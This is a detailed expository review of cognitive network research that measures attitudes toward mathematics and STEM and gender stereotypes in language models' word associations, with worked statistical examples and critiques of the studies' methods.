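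After many repetitions, the researchers correct the spelling and reduce each word to its stem, so that "equation" and "equations" count as one word. Each distinct word is a node, and an edge joins the cue to each of its responses. Words from the same answer are not joined to each other, so "numbers" and "difficult" would be connected only through "math". Some responses are also cues. For example, GPT-3 gave "physics" as a response to "science", which connects the words around the two subjects.

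### From ratings to labels

The next step turns the ratings into three labels: positive, neutral and negative. Gariboldi, Franchino and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts*, explain it most fully. They compare a word's ratings with all the other ratings from the same group of people or the same model, using the Kruskal-Wallis test. This test works with ranks. It puts all the ratings in order from lowest to highest, numbers them, and gives tied ratings the average of their positions. For two sets of ratings the statistic is

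H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × (R₁² / n₁ + R₂² / n₂) − 3(N + 1)

where N is the total number of ratings, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two sets, and R₁ and R₂ are the sums of their ranks. A high H means that the word's ratings bunch towards one end of the order.

Suppose a small group rates "hard" at 1, 2 and 2, and the group's other nine ratings are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The ranks for "hard" add up to 7 and the other ranks to 71, so H is 5.3, or 5.6 after a correction for ties. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 2% of the time. The threshold in these studies is 10%, so the difference is significant, and "hard" is labeled negative because its average is below that of the other ratings. A word whose p-value is above 0.1 is neutral. Gariboldi and colleagues also treat a word as neutral if it has fewer than three ratings.

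A word's label therefore depends partly on how high the group's other ratings are and on how often the word came up. Suppose another group's ratings of everything except "formula" are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. If six people in that group rated "formula" at 3, the midpoint of the scale, the test would label it negative (p = 0.05), because most of the other ratings are higher. If only three people had given it that rating, the label would be neutral (p = 0.14). Abramski and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05, to detect more departures from neutrality in a small sample, but this means that about one in ten words with no real difference will get a positive or negative label by chance.

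### Frames and auras

The semantic frame of a word is the set of words directly linked to it, called its associates. The word's valence aura is the most common valence label among those associates. Here is an invented frame for "physics" with ten associates.

| Label | Associates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | hard, difficult, complicated, boring, formula | 5 |
| Neutral | force, energy, laboratory | 3 |
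| Positive | space, discovery | 2 |

The word "physics" is neutral if the model rates it about the same as everything else. Its aura is still negative, because negative is the most common label among the words around it. That label doesn't have to be a majority, so the aura would be the same without "boring", when four words would be negative, compared with three and two for the other labels.

In the 2023 study, GPT-3 produced this combination for physics, which had a neutral label and a mostly negative frame. Gariboldi and colleagues see such cases as a reason to use networks alongside questionnaires, since students might not rate "exam" as strongly negative and yet associate it with fear and failure. Ratings and associations often agree, however. In *Complex networks map test anxiety and wellbeing levels*, student groups rated "exam" negatively and linked it mostly to negative words.

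An aura does not depend on how often each word came up. If a model answered "numbers" in every run and "dreadful" in only one, each would count as one word in the frame. Abramski and colleagues draw the one-off links as thinner lines in their diagrams, but all links count equally in the percentages.

### Mathematics in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The 2023 study used ten cues: math, physics, science, teacher, scientist, school, biology, art, chemistry and STEM. Abramski and colleagues ran each one at least 159 times per model, to match the 159 high-school students in the 2019 study. At three words a run, that gives roughly 480 responses per cue. About 5% of the answers broke the instructions by repeating the cue, and the researchers discarded them. All three models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. These are the figures for "math":

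| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words in the frame | 30 | 134 | 149 | 48 |
| Average rating of "math" | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Label of "math" | negative | negative | neutral | negative |
| Positive words in the frame | 6% | 18% | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral words in the frame | 33% | 32% | 53% | 44% |
| Negative words in the frame | 61% | 50% | 10% | 46% |

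The preprint, *Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4* (2023), has the same figures but calls GPT-3.5 "ChatGPT". The published abstract adds that the models associated math with negative concepts "in 6 cases out of 10", which is true only of GPT-3.

Both versions describe GPT-4's frame for math as positive and state that most of its associations were positive. But 53% of the words were neutral and 37% positive, so the aura is neutral by the study's own definition. The students' aura is negative by a single word. Of the 48 words in their frame, 22 (46%) were negative and 21 (44%) neutral, so labeling one or two words differently could have changed the aura.

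The negative share of words associated with math fell from 61% for GPT-3 to 10% for GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4 returned about 120 more neutral or positive words. The number of distinct negative words fell only from about 18 to about 15. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is better evidence of a change, because their frames were similar in size and the number of negative words fell from 67 to 15.

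GPT-3's words for math included "boring", "tedious" and "frustrating". GPT-3.5 added "stressful" and "dreadful", along with many technical terms such as "fractions" and "percentages", most of which it also rated negatively. GPT-4 still returned "frustrating", "intimidating" and "struggle". Abramski and colleagues suggest that better training data or human feedback during training could explain GPT-4's improvement over the earlier models, but OpenAI had not published enough about GPT-4 for them to tell.

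The researchers interpret the larger frames as a sign of richer knowledge in newer models. That may be partly right, but frame size also depends on how the words are collected. A higher temperature produces more unusual answers and so more distinct words, and the study gives a temperature only for GPT-3 (0.7). Frame size also depends on how the network is built. Gariboldi and colleagues reused the data from the same 159 students and found 100 neighbours for mathematics, about twice the 48 in the table. Their network covers more cue words, and its mathematics frame includes any cue to which a student answered "mathematics".

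Other subjects had more positive frames than math. The frame for science was mostly neutral and positive in GPT-3 and overwhelmingly positive in GPT-3.5, though GPT-3 also associated science with "hard" and "boring". GPT-3.5's frame for STEM was positive but included "math" as a negative word. The high-school students also had positive associations with science and negative ones with math. The study reports GPT-4's frames only for math, physics and school, so we can't tell whether this difference persisted across all ten cues.

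### Later studies

The 2024 conference paper *Cognitive Network Science Unveils Affective Bias in GPT Models* is a short summary of the 2023 study by the same authors. It contains no new data, so it doesn't count as a replication.

Gariboldi and colleagues collected new data by asking several groups of Italian students to do the task. They also had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights, imitate the students. Each prompt described a student by gender, age, course and family circumstances, and asked for answers that fitted this profile. Mathematics had a strongly negative aura among both human and simulated psychology students. Human physics students and researchers framed it positively.

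The simulated students also had a smaller vocabulary than the real ones. In the high-school group with high math anxiety, 28 simulated students produced a network of 520 distinct words, while 30 real students produced one of 1,207. But in the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had larger frames for math than the students did, so newer models do not always return more varied words than people. Gariboldi and colleagues and *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students* (2025) both tested whether these networks track math anxiety.

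Other researchers build the network from ordinary text. In a textual forma mentis network, a program links words that are closely related in a sentence's grammar, such as "love" and "weakness" in "love is a weakness". *Cognitive networks identify AI biases on societal issues in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Franchino and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 33,000 English and Italian texts about climate change, global warming and health misinformation, written by seven models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1. The prompts asked each model what it thought about the topic and told it to answer according to its "inner beliefs".

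In this version the model does not rate its own words. De Duro and colleagues took the emotions from a published lexicon that links English words to eight emotions, such as trust and fear. For each emotion they calculated

z = (n − μ) / σ

where n is the number of words in the text that the lexicon links to the emotion, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number in texts made of random emotional words. If a text has 18 trust words and random texts average 12 with a standard deviation of 3, z is 2. Values above 1.96 count as a significant presence of the emotion, and values below −1.96 as a significant lack.

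Trust was significantly present in at least 20% of each model's texts on climate change and global warming. Sadness, anger and disgust were often missing. Each of these emotions was significantly lacking in more than half of the texts from Claude 3 Haiku and the English version of GPT-3.5. Positive words were also linked to one another more often than when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels. De Duro and colleagues call this a positivity bias and warn that it could make serious problems seem less urgent.

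Their further interpretation is less convincing. They combine trust and anticipation into "fatalism", which they say might discourage people from acting, but the theory of emotions they use also links this combination to hope. They also had no comparable human texts, so the study shows that the models' language was more positive than random words but can't show whether it was more positive than what people would write.

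None of those topics is a school subject. *Mapping how LLMs debate societal issues when shadowing human personality traits* (Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella, 2026) comes closer, since two of its four topics are the gender gap in science and stereotypes in STEM. It has 190,000 texts from 19 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model wrote either as an AI assistant or as an invented person with 17 specified characteristics. So far the analysis mainly checks that the texts stick to the topic, by testing whether words such as "gender" and "gap" have more links than other words. It does not report auras for school subjects. There appear to be no published forma mentis results for any model released in 2026, so it is unclear whether the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 has continued.

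### Unpleasant subject matter and unpleasant subjects

A subject can have a negative aura because it deals with unpleasant things. GPT-3's negative words for chemistry included "poison", "pungent" and "acrid", which describe substances that chemists study. A frame for medicine would contain "disease" and "pain" even if it came from someone who loved medicine. GPT-3's negative words for physics were "hard", "difficult" and "complicated", which describe the experience of studying it. Abramski and colleagues point out this contrast, but the percentages count "poison" and "boring" the same way.

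In GPT-4's frames, the negative words for physics included "chaos" and "nuclear", which are terms from the subject itself, while those for math included "fearful" and "confusing". Comparing only the number of negative words would treat both lists as the same kind of evidence, but the math words are much more relevant to measuring subject-area bias.

In its one attempt to separate technical vocabulary from emotional language, the study removes every word that a standard lexicon links to an emotion and examines the labels of the remaining words.

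| Words for "math" with no listed emotion | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole frame | 37% | 56% | 74% | 84% |
| Positive, among these words | 18% | 12% | 39% | 7% |
| Neutral, among these words | 37% | 33% | 51% | 40% |
| Negative, among these words | 45% | 54% | 10% | 43% |

The paper's text swaps two of GPT-4's figures, giving 39% as the neutral share and 51% as the positive share. The 54% for GPT-3.5 is more interesting. An equation is not unpleasant in the way a poison is, so a low rating for "equation" is better evidence of a negative attitude to mathematics than a low rating for "poison" is of a negative attitude to chemistry.

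GPT-3.5's frame for school included "algebra", "lunch" and "detention", all labelled negative. When Abramski and colleagues replaced the model's ratings with scores based on human judgements, most of the words in the frame fell in the pleasant, calm range, and "algebra" was not negative. So the negative labels came partly from GPT-3.5's own ratings rather than from the usual tone of the words.

The lexicon alone is not enough, because a word like "poison" can carry emotion and still belong to chemistry. "Hard" may be a complaint or a fair description of a physics course. It would be better to have people sort the words into subject matter and attitude without knowing which model produced them. This seems feasible, since De Duro and colleagues had two people code themes in 100 climate texts, and they agreed well beyond chance, with kappa scores of 0.89 and 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement).

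### Describing an attitude and endorsing it

Even a response like "boring" to a school subject might not express the model's own attitude, if it has one. A model that returns "anxiety" for "math" may be reproducing the common phrase "math anxiety" from its training text, or predicting what a typical person would say. A teacher who enjoys math could give the same answer in a word-association game.

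The ratings are weaker evidence of the model's own attitude toward math than they seem. A rating of 1 for "anxiety" reflects how unpleasant anxiety is, whatever causes it. The low score still adds a negative word to the frame for math, although the model was not asked whether math deserves the association. The direct rating of "math" is closer to an evaluation of the subject, but GPT-3's average of 1.8 was identical to the students', and a good prediction of students' opinions would give the same result.

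The prompt refers to what comes to "your" mind and what a word inspires in "you", so the answers are at least presented as the model's own. Gariboldi and colleagues instead prompted the model to answer as a particular student. A negative frame in their study therefore depicts an anxious student, accurately or not, and is little evidence of how the same model would describe mathematics without an assigned role.

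Researchers could test whether a network reflects popular opinion or bias in the model by varying the prompt. They could compare answers to the standard prompt with answers to two others, one asking which words students associate with mathematics and one asking which words describe it accurately. If the standard answers matched the students' associations but not the words given as accurate, the network would mostly record popular opinion. If a model also called mathematics boring when asked for an accurate description, that would be stronger evidence of bias.

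Networks built from longer texts have a similar problem. The sentence "Some students wrongly think that mathematics is frightening" would probably link "mathematics" with "frightening", although it rejects the idea. One text in Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella's collection attributes the gender gap in science to history and institutions "rather than inherent ability". Anyone who looked only at the words near "gender" could mistake this argument against a stereotype for an example of one. Researchers with the full text can at least reread the sentence, but a response of three words and three numbers provides no such context.

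A developer who wants to know why a model returns "boring" for mathematics needs to know whether it is imitating students. The distinction matters less when the concern is what users see, because a student who asks a chatbot for a few words about mathematics sees "boring" either way.

### Whether models should be neutral about mathematics

Abramski and colleagues regard mathematics as a neutral concept and argue that developers should aim for neutral views of stigmatised subjects. Their reason is that children pick up anxiety about mathematics from parents and teachers, and they hope that a model without the negative associations could help reduce it.

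But the paper does not apply this standard evenly. If any departure from neutrality were a bias, the very positive frames that GPT-3.5 gave to science and art would be biased too, yet the paper mentions them mainly as a contrast to math. It also presents GPT-4's associations favorably, partly because they were closer to those of STEM experts, who are positive about mathematics. In practice, the target seems to be fewer negative words. The paper also accepts that a model completely free of bias is unlikely and perhaps undesirable.

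De Duro and colleagues worry about the opposite fault, and treat a model as biased when it leaves out fear and sadness on topics that call for them. The two positions are compatible, since climate change is dangerous and algebra is not. But together they show that researchers cannot call a network's aura good or bad until they have decided what a reasonable account of the topic would contain.

The labelling method also makes neutrality a problematic goal. A word is labelled neutral when its ratings are not clearly different from the model's other ratings, so mathematics could become neutral if the model rated everything else worse.

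Experts' associations are another possible standard, but researchers who chose a career in STEM are not typical, and a model that reproduced their associations might be of little help to a struggling student. Their answers can still show what a model leaves out. The STEM experts in the 2019 study linked mathematics with creativity and real-world applications, while GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 produced no positive associations with complex applications of mathematics. A teacher could object to that omission without deciding how positive a model's associations should be overall.

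## Measuring gender stereotypes by spreading activation through a word network

The networks in the previous section were built from a few cues, and a subject's frame included only the words directly linked to it. Direct links are enough to find unpleasant words around "math", but they are less useful for gender, because a network can contain a stereotype without an edge between "physics" and "man". For example, "boy" might lead to "rocket", "rocket" to "space" and "space" to "physics".

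Spreading activation adds up the indirect routes between two words. The researcher places activation on one word, lets it flow along the edges for a fixed number of steps, and treats the amount that reaches the other word as the strength of their association. Collins and Loftus proposed the idea in 1975 as a theory of human memory. It offers an explanation of priming, in which people recognise "doctor" faster just after hearing "hospital" than just after hearing "school".

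Some of the researchers who ran the 2023 study of mathematics networks have since turned this procedure into a test for gender stereotypes. Their first results were for personality traits such as "gentle" and "dominant", and a 2026 study added words for the arts and sciences.

### Twelve thousand cue words

Indirect routes appear only in a large network, so the method needs associations for much of the everyday vocabulary. Researchers had already collected these from people between 2011 and 2018 for the Small World of Words dataset. Participants saw a cue word and typed the first three words that came to mind. The English version used here has 12,282 cues, each with 100 sets of three responses.

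In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave the same cues to three language models. The journal version (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2025) identifies them as Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three were relatively small even then. The prompt asked for only the first three words the model associated with the cue, as short as possible, and gave the example of "sea" followed by "water, beach, sun". The researchers ran it 100 times per cue, which produced more than three million responses from each model.

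The human and machine datasets have the same shape, but the 100 repetitions in the human data come from 100 different people, so the result averages over a population. The machine repetitions come from one model answering the same prompt 100 times. *LLM-Generated Word Association Norms* (Abramski et al.), an earlier trial with Mistral, compared answers with and without participant profiles in the prompt. The larger dataset uses no profiles.

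The researchers then corrected spelling, turned plural nouns into singular ones and merged cues that had become identical, which left 11,545 cues. Some nonsensical responses remained. One participant had typed an apology for pressing the wrong key, and Mistral often returned "input" and "output", two words from the layout of the prompt. Abramski and colleagues left these in the published data because a simple rule could not remove them safely. For example, deleting "input" everywhere would remove it as a poor response to "monkey" but also as a good response to "feedback".

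### From answers to edges

Edges still join cues to responses, but each edge is now weighted by the number of times the response was given. If "cat" appears 20 times among the answers to "dog", the edge from "dog" to "cat" has a weight of 20. If "dog" appears 25 times among the answers to "cat", the researchers merge the two directions into one edge and keep the larger weight, 25.

Merging the two directions of an association into one edge loses some information about stereotypes. Suppose that "nurse" gets the answer "woman" 30 times, while "woman" gets "nurse" only twice. The network records one edge with a weight of 30, and activation can spread along it either way, so the edge doesn't distinguish thinking of nurses as women from thinking of women as nurses.

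Three filters follow. The first removes every word missing from WordNet, a large database of English words and their meanings. The second removes edges with a weight of 1, so each remaining edge came from at least two people or two runs of a model. The third keeps only the largest connected component, which is the biggest group of words in which a path connects any two words.

| | Distinct responses before filtering | Words in final network | Edges in final network | Average edges per word |
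|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 116,640 | 24,308 | 317,344 | 26.1 |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 20,339 | 199,103 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3 | 105,367 | 38,987 | 546,866 | 28.1 |
| Claude Haiku | 15,275 | 15,596 | 64,599 | 8.3 |

The final network can have more words than there were distinct responses, as Haiku's does, because it also includes cues.

The filters remove 73% of the edges in the human network but only 17% of those in Haiku's. People give many answers that nobody else gives, whereas Haiku repeats its answers, so few of its edges have a weight of 1. The human and model networks also connect words differently. Among the words that the human and Mistral networks share, only 23% of all the edges appear in both. The figure is 15% for Haiku and 13% for Llama 3.

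### How activation spreads

The word that receives the initial activation is the prime, and a word whose final level the researcher reads off is a target. At each step every word keeps half of its activation and passes the other half to its neighbours, in proportion to the weights of the edges. For a word *j*, the rule is

new level of j = ½ × old level of j + ½ × Σ (old level of i × wᵢⱼ / Wᵢ)

where the sum runs over the neighbours *i* of *j*, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between them, and Wᵢ is the total weight of all the edges at *i*. No activation enters or leaves the network after the start.

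Here is an invented network with four words and four edges:

| | nurse | doctor |
|---|---|---|
| woman | 3 | 1 |
| man | 1 | 3 |

In this example, "woman" starts with 100 units of activation. In the first step, it keeps 50 and passes on the other 50, with three quarters going to "nurse" (37.5) and one quarter to "doctor" (12.5). In the second step, "doctor" keeps half of its 12.5 units (6.25) and receives a quarter of the 25 units that "woman" now passes on (another 6.25), so it holds 12.5 again. In the same step, "nurse" and "doctor" pass some activation to "man", which "woman" cannot reach directly.

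| Step | woman | man | nurse | doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 40.6 | 9.4 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 35.9 | 14.1 | 35.2 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 33.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 | 17.2 |

The network is symmetrical, so starting at "man" gives the same numbers as starting at "woman", with the genders and jobs swapped. After two steps, "doctor" has 37.5 units of activation if it started at "man" and 12.5 if it started at "woman", so the network links "doctor" more strongly with "man".

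For the real networks, *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) sets the initial activation to the number of words in the network, which is 24,308 for the human one. This choice does not affect the final score, because doubling the initial activation doubles every later level, and the next stage of the calculation removes the scale. The number of steps is twice the network's diameter, which is the number of edges on the shortest route between the two words that are furthest apart. In the example, "nurse" and "doctor" are two edges apart, so the diameter is 2 and the rule would give four steps.

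The number of steps matters more than the starting amount. With each extra step, the activation depends less on where it started. By the tenth step, "doctor" holds 23.6 units if the activation started at "woman" and 26.4 if it started at "man", and eventually it would hold 25 in either case. In a larger network, each word's level approaches a value that depends only on the total weight of its edges. Too few steps would miss the indirect routes, and too many would measure only how well connected each word is. In the four-word example, the gap shrinks without changing direction, but in a real network the ranking of the gaps could change as steps are added.

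### From activation levels to a score

Well-connected words collect activation from almost any prime. "Home" would probably end with more activation than "pottery" whether the prime was "woman" or "man", so that difference doesn't measure a gender association. The researchers therefore arrange the final levels in a matrix, with one column per prime and one row per word, and normalise it twice. They divide each number by the length of its column (the square root of the sum of its squared values), then do the same with the rows. The choice of formula can affect the results, though an alternative gave the same pattern for the gender scores.

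In the four-word example after two steps, the columns have equal lengths, so only the division by rows changes the proportions. The row for "doctor" contains 12.5 and 37.5, and its length is √(12.5² + 37.5²) = 39.5. The normalised levels are 0.32 from "woman" and 0.95 from "man".

The real test uses five pairs of primes: woman and man, female and male, girl and boy, mother and father, feminine and masculine. Its targets are 25 adjectives that stereotypes attach to women, such as "gentle" and "emotional", and 25 that they attach to men, such as "dominant" and "logical". They come from an earlier study of gendered wording in job advertisements. For each adjective *t* and each pair of primes, the researchers take a difference:

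Diff(t) = level from the female prime − level from the male prime, if t is a female-stereotyped word

Diff(t) = level from the male prime − level from the female prime, if t is a male-stereotyped word

A positive difference matches the stereotype in both cases. In the example, "nurse" and "doctor" each have a difference of 0.63. With 25 adjectives and five pairs of primes, each list yields 125 differences.

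The Wilcoxon test for paired samples then checks whether the differences lean to one side. It ranks them by size, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Call that sum W. If the stereotype had no influence, W would average n(n + 1)/4 for *n* differences, and the test measures how far the actual sum lies from this value:

Z = (W − n(n + 1)/4) / √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24)

r = Z / √n

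The last line is the usual effect size for this test. The papers do not include their formula, but this one fits their numbers. When the researchers checked their networks against human reaction times, the human network scored 0.870, the maximum this formula allows for the 50 pairs in that check.

Five invented differences of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, −0.10 and 0.05 have ranks 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 when ordered by size, ignoring sign. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 13, compared with an expected 7.5, so Z is 5.5 / 3.71 = 1.48 and r is 0.66. If every difference were a tenth as large, the ranks and r would stay the same. As with WEAT, a high score reflects how consistent the differences are, not how large.

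### Scores for people and three models

The 2024 preprint, which reports the results, always subtracts the activation level produced by the male prime from the level produced by the female prime, so stereotypical results for male-stereotyped words are negative. The human score for these words, for example, appears as −0.695. The 2025 method paper reverses the subtraction for male-stereotyped words, as in the formulas above, and the table follows that convention. The percentages convert each score into the share of the ranks that belong to differences matching the stereotype. A network with no lean toward or against the stereotype would have 50%.

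| | Female-stereotyped words | Share of ranks | Male-stereotyped words | Share of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.686 | 90% | 0.695 | 90% |
| Mistral | 0.323 | 69% | 0.200 | 62% |
| Llama 3 | 0.153 | 59% | 0.722 | 92% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.669 | 89% | 0.412 | 74% |

All eight scores are in the stereotyped direction. With 125 differences, the highest possible score is about 0.87, so the human scores are closer to the maximum than they look. The human network also shows the male and female halves of the stereotype equally, unlike any of the models' networks. Llama 3's network is the most uneven. It links words such as "dominant" to male primes slightly more consistently than the human network does, but hardly favours female primes for words such as "gentle".

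Llama 3's score of 0.153 for female words is also weak evidence of any lean. By the formula above, it corresponds to a Z of 1.71. The preprint marks it as significant at the 5% level, which would be true only of a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the expected direction. The 125 differences are also not independent, because each adjective appears five times. If "nurturing" has an unusually strong link to motherhood in general, it can raise several differences at once. Standard significance tests assume independence, so they probably make all these results look more certain than they are. The large scores would likely still be significant under a stricter test, but Llama 3's score for female words might not be.

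Splitting the score in two avoids the ambiguity of the IAT's single relative score. If every adjective in a network were closer to male primes, the score for male words would be positive and the score for female words negative. Both of Haiku's scores are positive, so a general lean towards one gender cannot explain them.

The activation levels for individual word pairs show what drives the totals. "Mother" strongly activates "nurturing" in all four networks. "Masculine" activates many of the male-stereotyped words, but "father" activates few of them, so much of the male score may reflect the meaning of "masculine", which people use to describe behaviour, rather than a view of men. Some pairs go against the stereotype, such as in Haiku's network, where "courageous" is much more closely tied to "female" than to "male". Abramski and colleagues also trace the paths between such words to see which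 ideas connect them.

The researchers conclude that people had the strongest gender stereotypes overall and Mistral the weakest. This comparison is more direct than comparing a WEAT score with an IAT score, because they processed human and machine answers in the same way. But even when the average association among thousands of people is strong, individuals may differ greatly, and a single model's score has no equivalent variation.

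The human and machine networks are similar in more than the direction of the stereotype. Across all the pairs of primes and female-stereotyped words, the rank correlation with human activation levels was 0.67 for Mistral, 0.63 for Haiku and only 0.33 for Llama 3. For male-stereotyped words, all three correlations were about 0.65. Mistral's levels therefore track the human ones about as closely as Haiku's do, even though its bias scores are much lower. The two measures can differ because a network can link "nurturing" more strongly to "mother" than to "masculine", as the human network does, and still have small differences within most of the pairs.

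These results come from several papers but amount to one set of measurements. The 2025 method paper uses the same networks, primes and adjectives as the preprint, and its bar charts show the same pattern. The journal version of the dataset paper omits the gender analysis and only describes how to do it. The measurements cover stereotypes about personality rather than gender-STEM stereotypes, because none of the 50 adjectives names a school subject or a scientific profession. The male list does include "analytical", "logical" and "intellectual", which may matter for who seems suited to physics.

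### Associations, definitions and categories

Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, added the arts and sciences to the test. They mainly asked whether stereotypes are confined to loose associations or also appear in more formal knowledge about words. This question comes from dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, associative thinking (System 1) from slower, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Psychologists often attribute implicit bias to System 1 and the ability to correct it to System 2. The researchers expected definitions and categories to contain less bias than associations, because a doctor's sex has nothing to do with what the word "doctor" means.

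They built three networks, or layers, for people and three each for Mistral and Llama 3. Claude Haiku was not part of this study.

The association layer is the network described above. The definition layer connects each cue to the words in its definition, so "a person licensed to practice medicine" would connect "doctor" to "person", "licensed", "practice" and "medicine". The category layer connects a word to its synonyms, its antonyms, and broader and narrower categories. "Doctor" would connect to the synonym "physician", the broader category "medical professional" and the narrower category "neurologist". The researchers took the definitions and relations for the human version of the definition and category layers from WordNet. For the model versions, they asked each model to list the senses of every cue, then to define each sense and supply its related words.

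| Edges (average per word) | Associations | Definitions | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 317,344 (26) | 83,971 (10) | 94,541 (6) |
| Mistral | 199,103 (20) | 153,771 (18) | 236,931 (18) |
| Llama 3 | 546,866 (28) | 214,172 (23) | 110,430 (8) |

Only the association layer has weighted edges. In the other two, a word divides the activation it passes on equally among its neighbours.

Before measuring bias, the researchers tested whether the three layers contain different information. They represented each layer as a matrix of its connections, merged the two layers that lost the least information when combined, and calculated how distinct the remaining layers were from a single combined network. If that measure is highest with no mergers, each layer contains information the others lack. This was the result for the human layers, but for both models the measure was highest when the association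 and category layers were merged.

This is probably because the models supplied associations when the researchers asked for categories. "Chair" has no antonym, but a model asked for one tended to answer "table". Abramski and colleagues conclude that the models lack some of the knowledge of categories that people have. The prompt may also have contributed, since asking for antonyms implies that some exist. The researchers acknowledge that other prompts could have produced different networks.

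The gender test uses the same five pairs of primes and a longer list of 172 target words in four topics:

| Topic | Female-stereotyped words | Male-stereotyped words | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | gentle, emotional, nurture | dominant, logical, leader | 50 |
| Home and career | laundry, kitchen, wedding | salary, office, business | 50 |
| Art and science | poetry, dance, sculpture | physics, calculus, engineering | 36 |
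| Professions | nurse, librarian, secretary | engineer, surgeon, plumber | 36 |

Activation spreads with the same settings as before, and the researchers calculate separate effect sizes for the female and male words in each topic and layer. They show the results in charts but don't print the values.

In the human networks, the association layer had the strongest stereotypes in all four topics, and the definition and category layers had much weaker ones. Mistral and Llama 3 did not show this pattern. A topic could be stereotypical in one layer and counter-stereotypical in another, and within one layer some topics were stereotypical while others were counter-stereotypical.

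The structure of a dictionary helps explain why its definitions contain so little bias. If "woman" is defined as an adult female person and "man" as an adult male person, activation from either word will reach "doctor" mostly through "person", so it will arrive in similar amounts whatever people think about doctors. Consistent with this, "mother" and "father" gave similar activation to "parent", "birth" and "daycare" in the human definition layer.

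But thousands of volunteers produced the human associations by typing the first words that occurred to them, while the human definitions and categories come from a reference work whose compilers had time to choose neutral wording. So the drop in bias might reflect the difference between volunteers and lexicographers as much as a difference between two kinds of memory. The models' layers don't have this problem, because the same model wrote all three. The comparison would be fairer if the human definition layer were built from ordinary people's definitions of "nurse" and "engineer".

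This also limits the claim that definitions help people regulate their biases. The study compares collections of words and did not require anyone to resist a stereotype. It also does not test deliberate reasoning in models, because asking Llama 3 for a definition does not make it reason before answering. These results therefore do not conflict with Apsel and Jones's finding that reasoning lowered word-association scores in the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

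Abramski and colleagues describe the stereotypes in the models as random and unstable, but the charts show only that the scores vary between topics and layers. To show that the stereotypes are random, the researchers would have to collect the associations and definitions again and find that the pattern had changed. If Llama 3 produced the same odd pattern each time, its stereotypes would be stable but organised differently from people's.

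In Llama 3's definitions, female-stereotyped professions such as "nurse" and male-stereotyped ones such as "surgeon" both leaned towards female primes, while both lists of traits leaned towards male primes. The paper's discussion states the opposite, that all the professions were closer to men and all the traits closer to women, which contradicts the scores it has just described. Under either version, the definitions appear to associate professions as a whole with one gender and traits as a whole with the other. A score for only the male-stereotyped professions, or only the female-stereotyped ones, would have looked like evidence for or against a stereotype about that group.

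### Art and science words

The art and science topic has 18 words on each side. The art list ranges from "poetry" and "pottery" to broader terms such as "culture" and "creativity". The science list includes "chemistry", "astronomy", "computer" and "NASA". A large share of it is mathematical, with separate entries for "math" and "mathematics" as well as "calculus", "equation" and "number". The list also includes biology, although women are well represented in that subject in many countries and GPT-4 assigned it to "girl" in the example from Bai and colleagues.

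In the human association layer, art words were closer to the female primes and science words to the male ones, in line with the stereotype. The effect was weaker in the definitions and categories, as in the other three topics. The association result agrees with what the IAT finds in people, although the method is quite different. Participants in the Small World of Words neither sorted science words by gender nor knew that anyone would use their answers to measure stereotypes.

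In Llama 3's definitions layer, science words leaned towards male primes, which fits the stereotype, but male-stereotyped professions and career words leaned towards female primes. An average over the four topics would hide both results. The science result alone doesn't establish a gender-STEM stereotype, because the whole topic, including art words, could lean towards male primes. Science words would have to lean further towards male primes than art words do. Mistral had no consistent pattern across the three layers, and the scores for its female-stereotyped words changed less between layers than in the human networks.

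The professions topic is also relevant to STEM. Its male list includes "scientist", "engineer" and "astronaut" as well as "plumber", "farmer" and "judge", while its female list includes "technician". A score for professions therefore mixes scientific work with manual trades and public office. A researcher interested in science could regroup the words and recalculate the scores from the same networks, without asking people or models any new questions.

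### "Man" as humankind

In the human category layer, the researchers did not expect female-stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "laundry" to be closer to the male primes on average, but they were, with negative scores. Male-stereotyped words such as "doctor" and "business" were also closer to the male primes, with small positive scores.

Abramski and colleagues suggest that the male lean comes from the double meaning of "man". English has long used the word for all people, as in "man's best friend", and WordNet lists humankind among its senses. The network has only one node for each spelling, so activation that starts at "man" can spread through the sense "humankind" to words that have nothing to do with men. "Woman" has no equivalent sense. The male lean would then be partly a result of both senses of "man" sharing a node, though the custom of using "man" for everybody also reflects English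 speakers' treatment of men as the standard human being.

The explanation is plausible, and the existing data could test it. Of the five male primes, only "man" commonly refers to humanity as a whole. If the explanation is right, recalculating the scores without the pair "woman" and "man" should remove most of the male lean. If the lean remained for "boy" and "father", the cause would have to lie elsewhere in WordNet's categories.

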